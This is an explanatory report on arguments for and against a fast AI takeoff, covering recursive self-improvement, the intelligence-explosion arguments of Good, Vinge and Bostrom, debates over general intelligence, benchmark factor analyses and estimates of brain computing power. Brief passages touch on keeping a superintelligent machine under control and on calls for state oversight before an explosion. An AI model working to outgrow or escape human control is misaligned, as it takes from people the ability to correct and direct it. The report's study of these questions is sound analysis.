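# Will machines soon surpass people in insight and invention? The arguments for and against a fast takeoff

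## What is being claimed, and where does the claim come from?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of engineering that builds machines to do what people do by thinking. For more than sixty years, some mathematicians and philosophers have argued that these machines will out-think every human, design their own successors, and leave human inventors permanently behind. Some prominent figures in the AI industry now say that this process has begun. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* (August 2026) reports the view of Musk, an entrepreneur, and Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, along with replies from scientists who think it absurd.

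The machines in this debate are mostly large language models, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings that are adjusted during training on huge quantities of text and code. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, to work through many steps without a person directing each one. At the start of December 2026, current models included OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) describes how the historian Mark Humphries used GPT-6.2 Astra to identify the maker of an unsigned sketchbook from 1808. The model named a French aristocrat and found a travel journal of his; Claude Fable 5.2 named the same man but missed the journal. Humphries then confirmed the match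 by comparing the handwriting and the travel descriptions.

### Ability, timing and speed

This debate often combines three claims, each of which could be true while the others are false. The first is that machines will match the best human inventors and then surpass them. The second is that this will happen soon, which now usually means within a few years. The third is that once machines match people, they will far surpass them within a short time.

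Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that matches or exceeds human performance across most cognitive tasks. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2009) defines superintelligence as a general intelligence that vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. It is called fast if it takes months or less and slow if it takes many years.

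GovAI's September 2026 paper *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* uses "intelligence explosion" to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The term describes the pace of AI research, whereas "takeoff" describes how long machines take to get from one level of ability to another. An explosion could therefore begin while machines were still worse than people at many other things, as long as they were good at AI research.

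A person can expect a fast takeoff without expecting it soon. In his essay, Bostrom wrote that human-level AI did not seem imminent and might take a couple of decades, many decades or centuries, and that nobody was in a position to know. But he thought the step from there to superintelligence would likely be much quicker. A person can also accept that change is rapid today without seeing it as a runaway process. Robert Szczerba, a technology executive quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, allows that AI is already reshaping work and research but finds no evidence of a cycle beyond human control. So if a predicted date turns out to be wrong, that counts only against the claim about timing, and an impressive machine is not by itself evidence of how fast a takeoff would be.

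Some writers make a broader prediction about technology in general. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human research labour would probably compress decades of scientific and technological progress into years or months. This prediction covers medicines and materials as well as AI. It needs more support than a prediction of an explosion confined to AI research, because much of the work on a medicine takes place in laboratories and hospitals.

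### Insight, invention and test scores

In this report, insight means finding the idea that makes a problem tractable. For example, when Descartes described curves by coordinates, he turned hard questions in geometry into algebra that people could work through by rule. Psychologists focus more on the experience of insight. *Learning via Insight* (Kizilirmak, Colin and colleagues, 2020) describes a research field built around the feeling of sudden understanding that comes with a solution. The argument here depends only on whether a machine's idea is new and makes the problem tractable, not on whether the machine has that feeling.

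An invention is a new thing that works, such as a drug, a battery or a computer program. It may owe a great deal to insight or very little, since people built working steam engines long before anyone had a proper theory of heat. Turning an insight into an invention can also take a lot of work. Techno-Science's *What if AI made researchers and engineers more indispensable than ever?* gives the example of a material with remarkable properties in the laboratory. Manufacturers must be able to produce it in quantity, and engineers have to study its cost, durability and safety, build prototypes and adapt industrial equipment before anybody can buy a product that contains it.

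Most of the published evidence about AI models comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Humanity's Last Exam has about 2,500 questions at doctoral level across many subjects. ARC-AGI consists of visual puzzles that require a model to learn a skill it did not meet in training. Such tests are useful for comparing models, but less useful as evidence of insight, because somebody else has usually chosen the question and already knows that it has an answer. A researcher has to pick a question worth asking, often without knowing whether it can be answered, and has no marking scheme to consult.

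Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports on a study in which 900 AI agents in 35 laboratories produced rigorous research, but it was less novel than human work and still needed human guidance. According to Live Science, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the AI researcher Miles Brundage have proposed a stricter standard for AGI, a list of ten tasks that includes writing Oscar-worthy screenplays and making Nobel-worthy discoveries. Such tasks are much closer to what people mean by invention, but judging them is slow and contentious, which is one reason laboratories still publish benchmark scores.

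Two other measures often appear in arguments about how fast AI is improving. The first is the time horizon, used by the research organisation METR, which expresses a model's ability as a length of human work. METR takes tasks whose duration for a skilled person it knows or can estimate, gives them to a model, and works out the task length at which the model succeeds at a stated rate, often 50 per cent. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model may need only minutes, so the figure doesn't measure how long it can run. It also doesn't mean that the model can do half of all two-hour jobs, because the result depends on the tasks METR includes, which lean towards software.

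The research group Epoch AI combines results from more than fifty benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Once models get nearly everything right on a test, that test can no longer separate a good model from a better one. Using both easy and hard tests lets Epoch place old and new models on one scale and draw a trend through them. However, readers can easily mistake a trend in this score for a trend in intelligence itself.

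### From Good to Bostrom

The argument about speed is older than any of these measures. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a 1959 lecture at IBM, the British statistician I. J. Good predicted that people would use a good enough machine to design a better one. He expected an "explosion" to follow, with machines taking over all the problems of science and technology.

Six years later Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, turned the thought into a short deduction. Suppose somebody builds a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, the machine can design better machines than people can, and human intelligence is soon left far behind. Such a machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people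 how to keep it under control.

Good's deduction assumes a machine that already exists and beats people at everything. He treated whether anyone could build it as a separate question, offering a theory of the brain as a guide and guessing that the first such machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He also left the repetition implicit. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) describes how one system designs a second, which designs a third, each better than the last at AI research among other things. Good's premises do not specify how much better each successor is or how long each round takes, and the speed of a takeoff depends on both.

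Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, named the idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He took "singularity" from a remark of John von Neumann's about accelerating technology, and used it for the point at which intelligence greater than ours begins to drive progress and our old models of the world stop working. (Ord reserves the word for mathematical models in which growth reaches infinity in a finite time, and doubts that anyone in the field expects that to happen in reality.) Good had thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would appear within the twentieth century. Vinge, relying largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

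Vinge argued by analogy that the change would be fast. Animals adapt at about the pace of natural selection, which works by trial and error on living creatures over generations. People can run trials in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials much faster still would open a comparable gap between themselves and us. Vinge distinguished a mind that merely runs faster from one that is better in kind, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. He also said his forecast could fail if people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware. Hardware would then stop improving, and the runaway would never start.

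The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the mechanism most starkly in his 2009 essay, and later built an influential version of the argument on it in his book *Superintelligence*. He imagined a "seed AI", an easily modified program clever enough to write a smarter version of itself. That version does the same, each cycle is quicker than the last, and radical superintelligence arrives within weeks or even hours. He added that people need decades to train a successor, while a machine can be copied at once with everything its predecessors have learned, a point missing from Good's passage. Bostrom also kept the phrase about the last invention, arguing that a superintelligence would by definition be better at inventing than we are.

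### The self-improvement loop and its present defenders

Present-day versions of the argument start from the fact that AI systems already help developers write code, run experiments and analyse results. If that help makes the next model better, or brings it sooner, the next model can take over a larger share of the work on its own successor. This process is called recursive self-improvement, and it does not require a program that rewrites itself overnight. Ord uses the term broadly enough to include cases where people still do almost all of the work, and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out.

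In that broad sense, the loop already exists and is rather ordinary. The Cambridge computer scientist Jon Crowcroft told Live Science that using tools to make better tools is as old as flint, and in computing as old as the compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Bostrom, whom The Week also quotes, sees only "first stirrings" of self-improvement in current systems. He compares these systems to a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job, because they do not keep learning from their work.

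It is less clear whether the loop speeds up. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes two opposing forces. Self-improvement speeds progress up, while diminishing returns slow it down, as each further advance takes more research than the last. Those who expect self-improvement to outweigh diminishing returns rely heavily on the fact that AI systems can be copied. According to GovAI, only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, and automating the work could add the equivalent of millions more because many copies of an AI system can run in parallel.

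*The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that the paper's backers include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, along with scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic. They write that an intelligence explosion could happen, but they do not predict that it will. *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), from the Greek outlet InfoCom, adds that the company scientists signed in a personal capacity, and that the paper lists hardware limits, incomplete automation and diminishing returns as things that could slow or prevent an explosion.

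Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, was less guarded, writing on 22 November 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving." The day before, a mathematician at Anthropic had announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, found with Claude's help. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) sets out Wang's reasoning. In December 2024, models began to solve the hardest problems in an American school mathematics competition, which he thinks demand more intellect than most office work. The models were still poor at office work, which he attributed to a lack of knowledge, context and practical means. Two years of work on those gaps produced the coding and cybersecurity abilities of current models. Wang expects similar progress in research, and *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (Anews, 2026) reports his view that AI could soon become "clearly superhuman"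 at improving itself.

The argument uses success in mathematics as a measure of general intelligence and assumes that everything else can be supplied. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes his list of what is still missing: "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation". Including experimentation is a large concession, because an experiment can take years however clever the person or machine that designed it.

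Some critics start from that point and argue that invention needs trials in the world as well as thought. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate answer takes almost no effort, with biomedicine, where every test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Other critics deny that intelligence is a single quantity in which machines could overtake people. For this reason, *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) rejects the picture of one mind that raises itself to godlike intelligence.

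## Is intelligence a single quantity?

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued against a single scale of intelligence in an April 2017 essay. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* draws intelligence as a line that rises from a small animal to a genius, which makes it easy to imagine machines further along. Kelly compared this picture to the old ladder of life, with lower animals at the bottom and people at the top, and argued that both are unscientific. Bacteria have been evolving for as long as our ancestors have, so neither ranks above the other.

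Kelly argued that a mind combines many kinds of thinking, such as deduction, spatial reasoning, and short-term and long-term memory, and that each kind varies separately. He invited readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla, and said that no scientific evidence supports any such ranking. A squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a calculator beats everybody at arithmetic. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because machines have no single threshold to cross. He expected hundreds of new kinds of mind, each ahead of us in some respects and behind in others. He admitted that somebody might yet discover a universal measure of intelligence.

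Kelly also argued that nobody can build a mind that is best at everything, because every design involves trade-offs. After two centuries of industry, machines as a class can move faster, lift more and cut better than the human body, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. However, trade-offs limit what a designer can do with fixed resources, and a machine may use far more memory and electricity than a brain. Such a machine could beat people at every task, even if a more specialised machine beat it at each one.

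The systems released since 2017 only partly fit Kelly's forecast. He thought none of the new minds would be general-purpose, but a single language model can now translate, write programs and prove theorems. Its abilities are still very uneven, though. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, quoted in The Week, wrote in August 2026 that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". They think people imagine a ladder because the machines talk like us.

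### Are people general?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, denies that even people have general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports the exchange that followed in December 2025 when he said so on a podcast. He argued that human intelligence is highly specialised, though it feels general to us. His main example was chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they cannot hold enough possible moves in memory.

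Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universal intelligence would do well at every task a computer could pose. Hassabis used "general" in a less demanding sense, for a system whose design would let it learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but he found it remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747.

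LeCun and three colleagues answered him at length a few months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that what a brain could learn with unlimited resources is irrelevant, because people with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems and don't notice the rest. Kelly had made much the same point about computers, which are all equivalent only if you ignore how long they take. This seems right for a dispute about takeoff, which concerns how much machines will do in a given number of months. But Hassabis's remark about invention still stands, because human abilities evidently carry over to problems very unlike the ones that shaped them.

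Both sides appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem. David Wolpert and William Macready, who published it in 1997, showed that if every possible problem is equally likely, all methods of searching for the best solution do equally well on average.

A card game shows why results of this kind hold. Someone lays three cards face down, each red or black, turns over two and asks you to guess the third. Whatever colours you see, two arrangements remain possible, one with a red third card and one with a black one. So over all eight possible arrangements of the three cards, every guessing rule is right half the time. You can do better only if some arrangements are more likely than others, for instance because the dealer prefers packs of one colour.

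The theorem therefore rules out a method that beats all others on every conceivable problem, but not one that beats all others on the problems people actually have. This is because the world has regularities, such as planetary orbits and grammar, that make some problems much more likely than others. The theorem applies equally to brains and machines, so it favours neither.

Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to argue against definitions of AGI that cover everything computable. They say that a system that divided finite energy among infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. This is a fair objection to universal intelligence, although it assumes that learning one task doesn't help with the next. It is a weak objection to a machine that only has to match the range of human work.

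LeCun's denial does not imply that people will stay ahead. He and his co-authors propose aiming for an AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes him as acknowledging that machines will "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent". He objects to the word "general" and disagrees with people who expect all this within a year or two.

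### Two arguments for a single number

Psychologists have evidence for what they call general intelligence. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. From a table of such scores, a statistician can find the weighted combination that captures the most variation between people. Psychologists call the common factor behind it g. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), g typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation, which leaves roughly half unexplained. Values of g from different sets of tests correlate above 0.95, and g strongly predicts how people do at school and at work.

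Researchers disagree about why the scores go together. Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that each test might draw on many small processes, so that any two tests correlate because they share some of them. A more recent theory, mutualism, holds that abilities help one another grow in childhood, as reading might build the vocabulary that makes later reasoning easier. If either Thomson or mutualism is right, g is a useful index, like a country's average income, but nothing in the brain corresponds to it. The dispute matters for self-improvement because a designer who found a single underlying cause of intelligence could raise every ability at once, but may have to improve the causes separately if there are many.

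Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter took a more abstract route in 2007. Their definition, as Goldfeder and colleagues quote it, is that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formula for it is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing actions, and $\mu$ is an environment, a task that responds to those actions and gives rewards. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays within a fixed limit. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$, on a scale from 0 to 1. $K(\mu)$ measures the environment's complexity as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The formula multiplies the agent's expected reward in each environment by a weight and adds up the results. The weight halves with each extra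 bit, so it is 1 in 1,024 for a ten-bit program and about 1 in a million for a twenty-bit program.

This gives Kelly's universal measure, at least in theory. It scores squirrels, people and machines without reference to what people are good at. It also avoids the no-free-lunch theorem, because simple environments count for more than complicated ones. But nobody can calculate the score, because no program can work out $K$ for every environment. $K$ also depends on the programming language. A language that shortened one environment's program by twenty bits would multiply that environment's weight by about a million.

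Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't show that intelligence is a single quantity, because any set of abilities yields a single number once someone chooses the weights, as they did. Two agents can have the same total while being good at quite different things. Only data can show whether abilities in fact rise and fall together.

### One factor across AI models

Researchers have run Spearman's kind of analysis on AI models, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) found that a general factor explained 65.6 per cent of the variation among 591 models across 12 tests. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) found a figure of 75 per cent for eight tasks in Danish. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also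 found 75 per cent, for 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks.

The earliest study of this kind, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023), examined 29 models and found three separate factors, for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that comprehension, the largest factor, correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. These moderate correlations are consistent with a general factor above the three, but a model's score on one factor would be a poor guide to its score on another.

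Benchmark scores agree partly because a model from 2025 beats one from 2022 at nearly everything. Krakauer tried to remove this effect from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. One component explained 90 per cent of the variation before he subtracted the improvement expected from each model's release date, and 77 per cent afterwards.

Krakauer also thinks the common component has weakened. On four benchmarks, it explained 92 per cent of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64 per cent among those released after September 2024, when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. But the second figure comes from four models, which he says are too few to establish the change.

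Krakauer also finds that most of the remaining correlations between benchmarks are negative after the common component is removed, which he interprets as a sign of specialisation. This result is almost inevitable, because removing a component to which five tests contribute about equally forces the remaining correlations to average about −0.25. Krakauer's average is −0.24. The way the benchmarks group together is more informative, since difficult mathematics still correlates with doctoral-level science, and school arithmetic with programming.

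Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how different benchmarks rank models. Across 17 benchmarks, the median correlation is 0.73. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones, so a model's rank in one subject predicts its rank in another almost as well as it predicts its rank on a similar test. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* cautions that comparing models released years apart raises some of these figures.

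Epoch built the ECI on this regularity. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which resembles the one examiners use to compare candidates who sat different papers. Every model has one capability, $C_m$. Every benchmark has a difficulty, $D_b$, and a slope, $a_b$, which says how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The predicted score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

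$$\text{score}_{m,b}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50 per cent. If $a_b(C_m-D_b)$ is 2, it is 88 per cent, and if it is −2, it is 12 per cent. The curve is nearly straight in the middle and flattens at both ends, where a test is too hard or too easy to distinguish between models. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predictions as close as possible to the recorded scores. The method can compare an old model with a new one even if they share no benchmarks, provided that other models were tested on benchmarks from both periods.

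The formula gives each model only one capability score, so the index cannot by itself show that one is enough. The evidence for that comes from how well the curves fit and from the correlations. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that a single dimension dominated the scores in an earlier version of the ECI, which combined 39 benchmarks. It called what remained "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models.

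Even where one dimension fits, its units are partly a matter of convention. Adding ten points to every capability score and every difficulty score changes no prediction, so Epoch has to choose the zero point. It also has to choose the size of a point. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) compares the ECI to IQ. Going from an IQ of 115 to 130 is not really the same gain in cleverness as going from 85 to 100, and equal steps in the ECI need not be equal gains in capability either.

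### From models to people

None of these studies places people and machines on one scale. A correlation describes how scores vary within the tested group and is unaffected by how high or low they are. If every AI model scored 40 points lower on one test, the correlations and the share of variation explained by the first component would stay the same, even though the models might have fallen from far above human level to far below it. A strong common factor among machines is therefore compatible with any pattern of strengths and weaknesses compared with people.

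The factor also does not measure abilities that nobody tested. The neuropsychological study presents its 75 per cent figure partly as a criticism of current benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. Like g, the factor has several possible causes. The models learn from overlapping collections of text, and their developers train them with well-known benchmarks in mind. Ilić and Gignac preferred the term "general achievement", since a model may score well because it has learned a great deal, without being good at unfamiliar problems.

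A small example illustrates Kelly's objection by showing how a comparison of intelligence can depend on the weights given to different abilities. Suppose a person scores 70 on each of two abilities, and a machine scores 95 on the first and 50 on the second. With equal weights, the machine is ahead by 72.5 to 70. If the first ability has a weight of 0.4 and the second 0.6, the machine scores 68 and is behind. The two tie when the first weight is 4/9, or about 0.44, and the scores themselves provide no basis for choosing a weight above or below that value.

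If the machine improves on its weaker ability until it scores 95 and 75, it is ahead whatever the weights, provided neither is negative. It would still be ahead if someone stretched or squeezed the scale for either ability. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine in this way, as one that surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity, so we would not need a single measure of intelligence to recognise one. Without a single measure, though, we could not say when a machine that was still behind in some activities had become "smarter" overall.

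Kelly's argument refutes the idea of a single point at which machines overtake people, but machines could still overtake people at invention. A machine could be worse than people at cooking, comforting a child and a hundred other things, and still out-invent them if it were better at the abilities that invention uses. Being better at AI research would be enough for an intelligence explosion. The economist Noah Smith makes a similar point in Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today*. He writes that humans took over the planet even though chimpanzees have better working memory and rabbits have sharper hearing. He thinks that machines may never have much better taste or judgement than a thoughtful person, but will transform science anyway through speed, memory and breadth of reading.

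Smith's argument works best where a strength can make up for a weakness, which is often not the case. For example, a researcher who is brilliant at proofs but hopeless at choosing problems may produce very little. Multiplying the two scores instead of averaging them reflects this. The person then scores 4,900 and the first machine 4,750, despite the machine's 95 in one ability. If the machine does the part it is good at and the person does the rest, they score 6,650 together. In work of this kind, an uneven machine first makes human researchers more productive, and replaces them only when its weakest necessary ability is good enough.

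### How uneven are current systems?

Current AI systems still have what researchers call a jagged profile, far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that some models were arguably superhuman in particular fields but struggled with tasks that people find fairly easy. He nevertheless thought superintelligence could be only a year to 18 months away. NDTV reported his remarks in *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026).

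Musk had said the proof showed that superintelligence was here. LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself everywhere in all conditions, and that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. He added that no robot came close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. Other users objected that the teenager also has 17 years of experience of the world, and that driverless cars already carry paying passengers. Both objections are reasonable and make the gap between people and machines look smaller, but a gap remains. The example provides little evidence about mathematics, though, because proving theorems doesn't require the ability to drive.

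Models are also uneven in abilities closer to thinking itself. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) describes a test by Hector Zenil of King's College London and colleagues, who wanted a measure that did not start from human intelligence. They asked models to find the rule behind a sequence and predict how it would continue, and used a mathematical theory of randomness to decide what was predictable at all. Some newer models did worse than older ones. The same article reports that ChatGPT supplied the main idea for solving a 60-year-old problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model can evidently score low on an abstract test and still produce a good mathematical idea, and it is unclear how well such a test measures the ability to invent.

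The gap in learning from experience probably matters more. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead development of Google's Gemini models, said around May 2026 that models were strong at code and mathematics but still could not learn from experience, as The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* reports. Bostrom's perpetual new recruit has the same weakness. Written notes can partly make up for it, since a model can read what it tried yesterday. But notes are a poorer substitute for the sense of which reactions are worth trying that a chemist develops over years of failed ones.

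## How much of the human brain controls the body, and does it matter?

Much of what a human brain does has little to do with insight. It controls breathing and balance, processes vision, and guides the fingers. Several writers have therefore concluded that comparing machines with brains is misleading, but they draw opposite lessons. Some argue that only part of the brain does abstract thinking, so a machine could match a human researcher with less computing power than a whole brain has. Others argue that thought develops from perception and movement, so a machine without a body lacks the foundation for it.

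### One premise, two conclusions

Scaruffi (2016), in *Intelligence is not Artificial*, argues that it is a mistake to compare people with machines on mental tasks alone, because the brain evolved as one of many organs that keep an animal alive until it can reproduce. Alan Turing's test leaves bodies out of the comparison, since a judge only exchanges written messages with a hidden person and a hidden computer. Scaruffi would instead give a robot and a person a football and see who dribbles better. He guessed that an android might play decent football in about the year 3450.

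However, what the brain evolved to do does not settle which human abilities we should compare with those of machines. Brains did not evolve to prove theorems, yet some people prove them. Dribbling would be the right test of whether machines will replace footballers, but the question here is whether they will surpass people at invention.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2018, in remarks that *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) quotes. He said that a program with a "brain" much smaller than an insect's can play chess far better than any person, though people once thought the game drew on all of a player's intelligence. Byrnes finds the size comparison plausible, since a superhuman chess program may need fewer than 50 million adjustable numbers, while a honey bee has perhaps a billion synapses, the connections between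 nerve cells. Christiano thought that science makes better use of a human brain than chess does, but that nobody knows how much better. He could imagine a mind only as clever as a crow, but designed for science, beating people at it.

*The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (Millidge, 2022) applies similar reasoning to language. Millidge assumes that people's language ability sits mainly in two areas of the brain, which together have 400 to 700 million neurons. With about a thousand connections per neuron, they have 400 to 700 billion connections. Google's PaLM, a leading language model at the time, had about 540 billion adjustable numbers, so he concluded that such models should be at roughly human level in language, give or take a factor of ten. This calculation is weak because it counts only those two areas. Understanding a story about a kitchen also takes memory and a sense of how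 objects behave, and the brain's whole outer layer has more than 20 times as many neurons as Millidge counted.

Kelly accepts that people think with their whole bodies, including the gut's nervous system, which he says guides decisions we consider rational. But he infers only that a silicon mind would think differently from ours. He regards that difference as AI's main asset, so his point about the body gives no reason to expect machines to fail at invention.

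### Where the neurons are

According to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, the average human brain has about 86 billion neurons. About 16 billion of these, or 19 per cent, are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that language, reasoning and planned action depend on. Frederico Azevedo and colleagues, whose 2009 count is the usual source for these figures, found another 69 billion in the cerebellum, a compact structure at the back of the head, best known for its role in balance and smooth movement. That leaves only about a billion for everything else, including the brainstem, which regulates breathing and heartbeat, so keeping a body alive evidently takes very few neurons.

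The cerebellum contains about four-fifths of the brain's neurons, but it contributes to thinking as well as movement, so not all of those neurons can be counted as controlling the body. In 1998 Jeremy Schmahmann and Janet Sherman described patients with damage to the cerebellum who had trouble with planning, abstract reasoning and finding words. In 2011 Randy Buckner and colleagues scanned 1,000 people and matched each part of the cerebellum with the part of the cortex whose activity rose and fell in step with its own. Most of the cerebellum matched regions that serve memory, planning and similar functions rather than movement or sensation.

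Large parts of the cortex, too, handle sight, touch and movement rather than thought. In a 2020 report on the brain's computing power for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated that the visual cortex holds between 1 and 10 per cent of the brain's neurons, or between a twentieth and half of those in the cortex. He explains that better figures are hard to get because neuroscientists mostly do not know what task a given circuit performs, except in the circuits closest to the senses and muscles. They have had a wiring map of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986, but at the time of the report nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

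Comparisons between species offer another way to estimate the body's share. A cow's brain is well over 100 times the size of a mouse's, although the cow is no cleverer. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* suggests that a bigger body gives the brain more routine work, with more touch nerves to monitor, larger retinas and more muscle fibres to control. In the 1970s Harry Jerison summarised the pattern across mammals with the formula

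$$E = 0.12\,P^{2/3}$$

where $P$ is the animal's body mass and $E$ its expected brain mass, both in grams. Under this rule, an animal eight times as heavy as another has a brain only four times as heavy. A person of 65 kilograms should have a brain of about 194 grams. A typical human brain weighs about 1,350 grams, or seven times as much.

Biologists call this ratio the encephalization quotient. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* describes a common interpretation of it, that an animal with a large brain for its body needs a smaller share of that brain to control the body and can use the rest for flexible thinking. On the crudest version of this reading, a seventh of the human brain would run the body, whereas counting the cerebellum gave four-fifths. Neither number is a measurement. One problem with the interpretation is that capuchin monkeys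 have a higher quotient than gorillas but do not have greater cognitive ability. Scaruffi notes that a squirrel monkey's brain makes up 5 per cent of its body weight, compared with 2 per cent in people.

Having many neurons does not guarantee inventiveness. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human total. But 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, possibly because of the elephant's special needs in sensation and movement, leaving only about 6 billion in the rest of the brain.

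Human intelligence apparently does not come from devoting an unusually small share of the brain to the body. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the human ratio of cortical to other neurons is what one would expect in a primate, and that some other primates have a higher ratio. Humans have more neurons in total than any other primate, though even that may not be the whole explanation. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, describe a dispute over the largest whales, in which one counting method suggests that they have more cortical neurons than people and another predicts only a few billion.

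### From neurons to computing power

A forecast of when machines might match people depends on how much computing a brain does. Researchers usually express this in operations per second, where an operation is a simple calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

The roboticist Hans Moravec began with the eye, because scientists understood its circuits fairly well. The retina detects features such as edges and motion, and an engineer can write a program to do the same and see how much computing it needs. Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, assumed that the visual cortex does as much computing for its size as the retina. By his estimate it was a thousand times deeper than the layer of neurons behind one basic retinal operation, and the eye handles ten images a second, so the cortex would perform the equivalent of 10,000 retinal operations a second.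 A typical computer of the day needed two minutes for one. Moravec concluded that computer vision was 100,000 times too slow, and that a whole brain was about a million times more powerful than a computer. (He made a slip on the way. Ten thousand operations a second is 36 million an hour, not 3 million, which makes the gap for vision about 1.2 million.)

Moravec later estimated the retina's computing at $10^9$ calculations a second. Carlsmith notes that the whole brain is between a thousand and a million times larger, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. This gives $10^{12}$ to $10^{15}$ calculations a second for the brain. But the retina does more than detect edges and motion. For example, it can anticipate where a moving object will be and signal when something expected fails to appear. Artificial neural networks that predict the retina's output in more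 detail need far more computing, and scaling up from them gives much higher figures for the brain.

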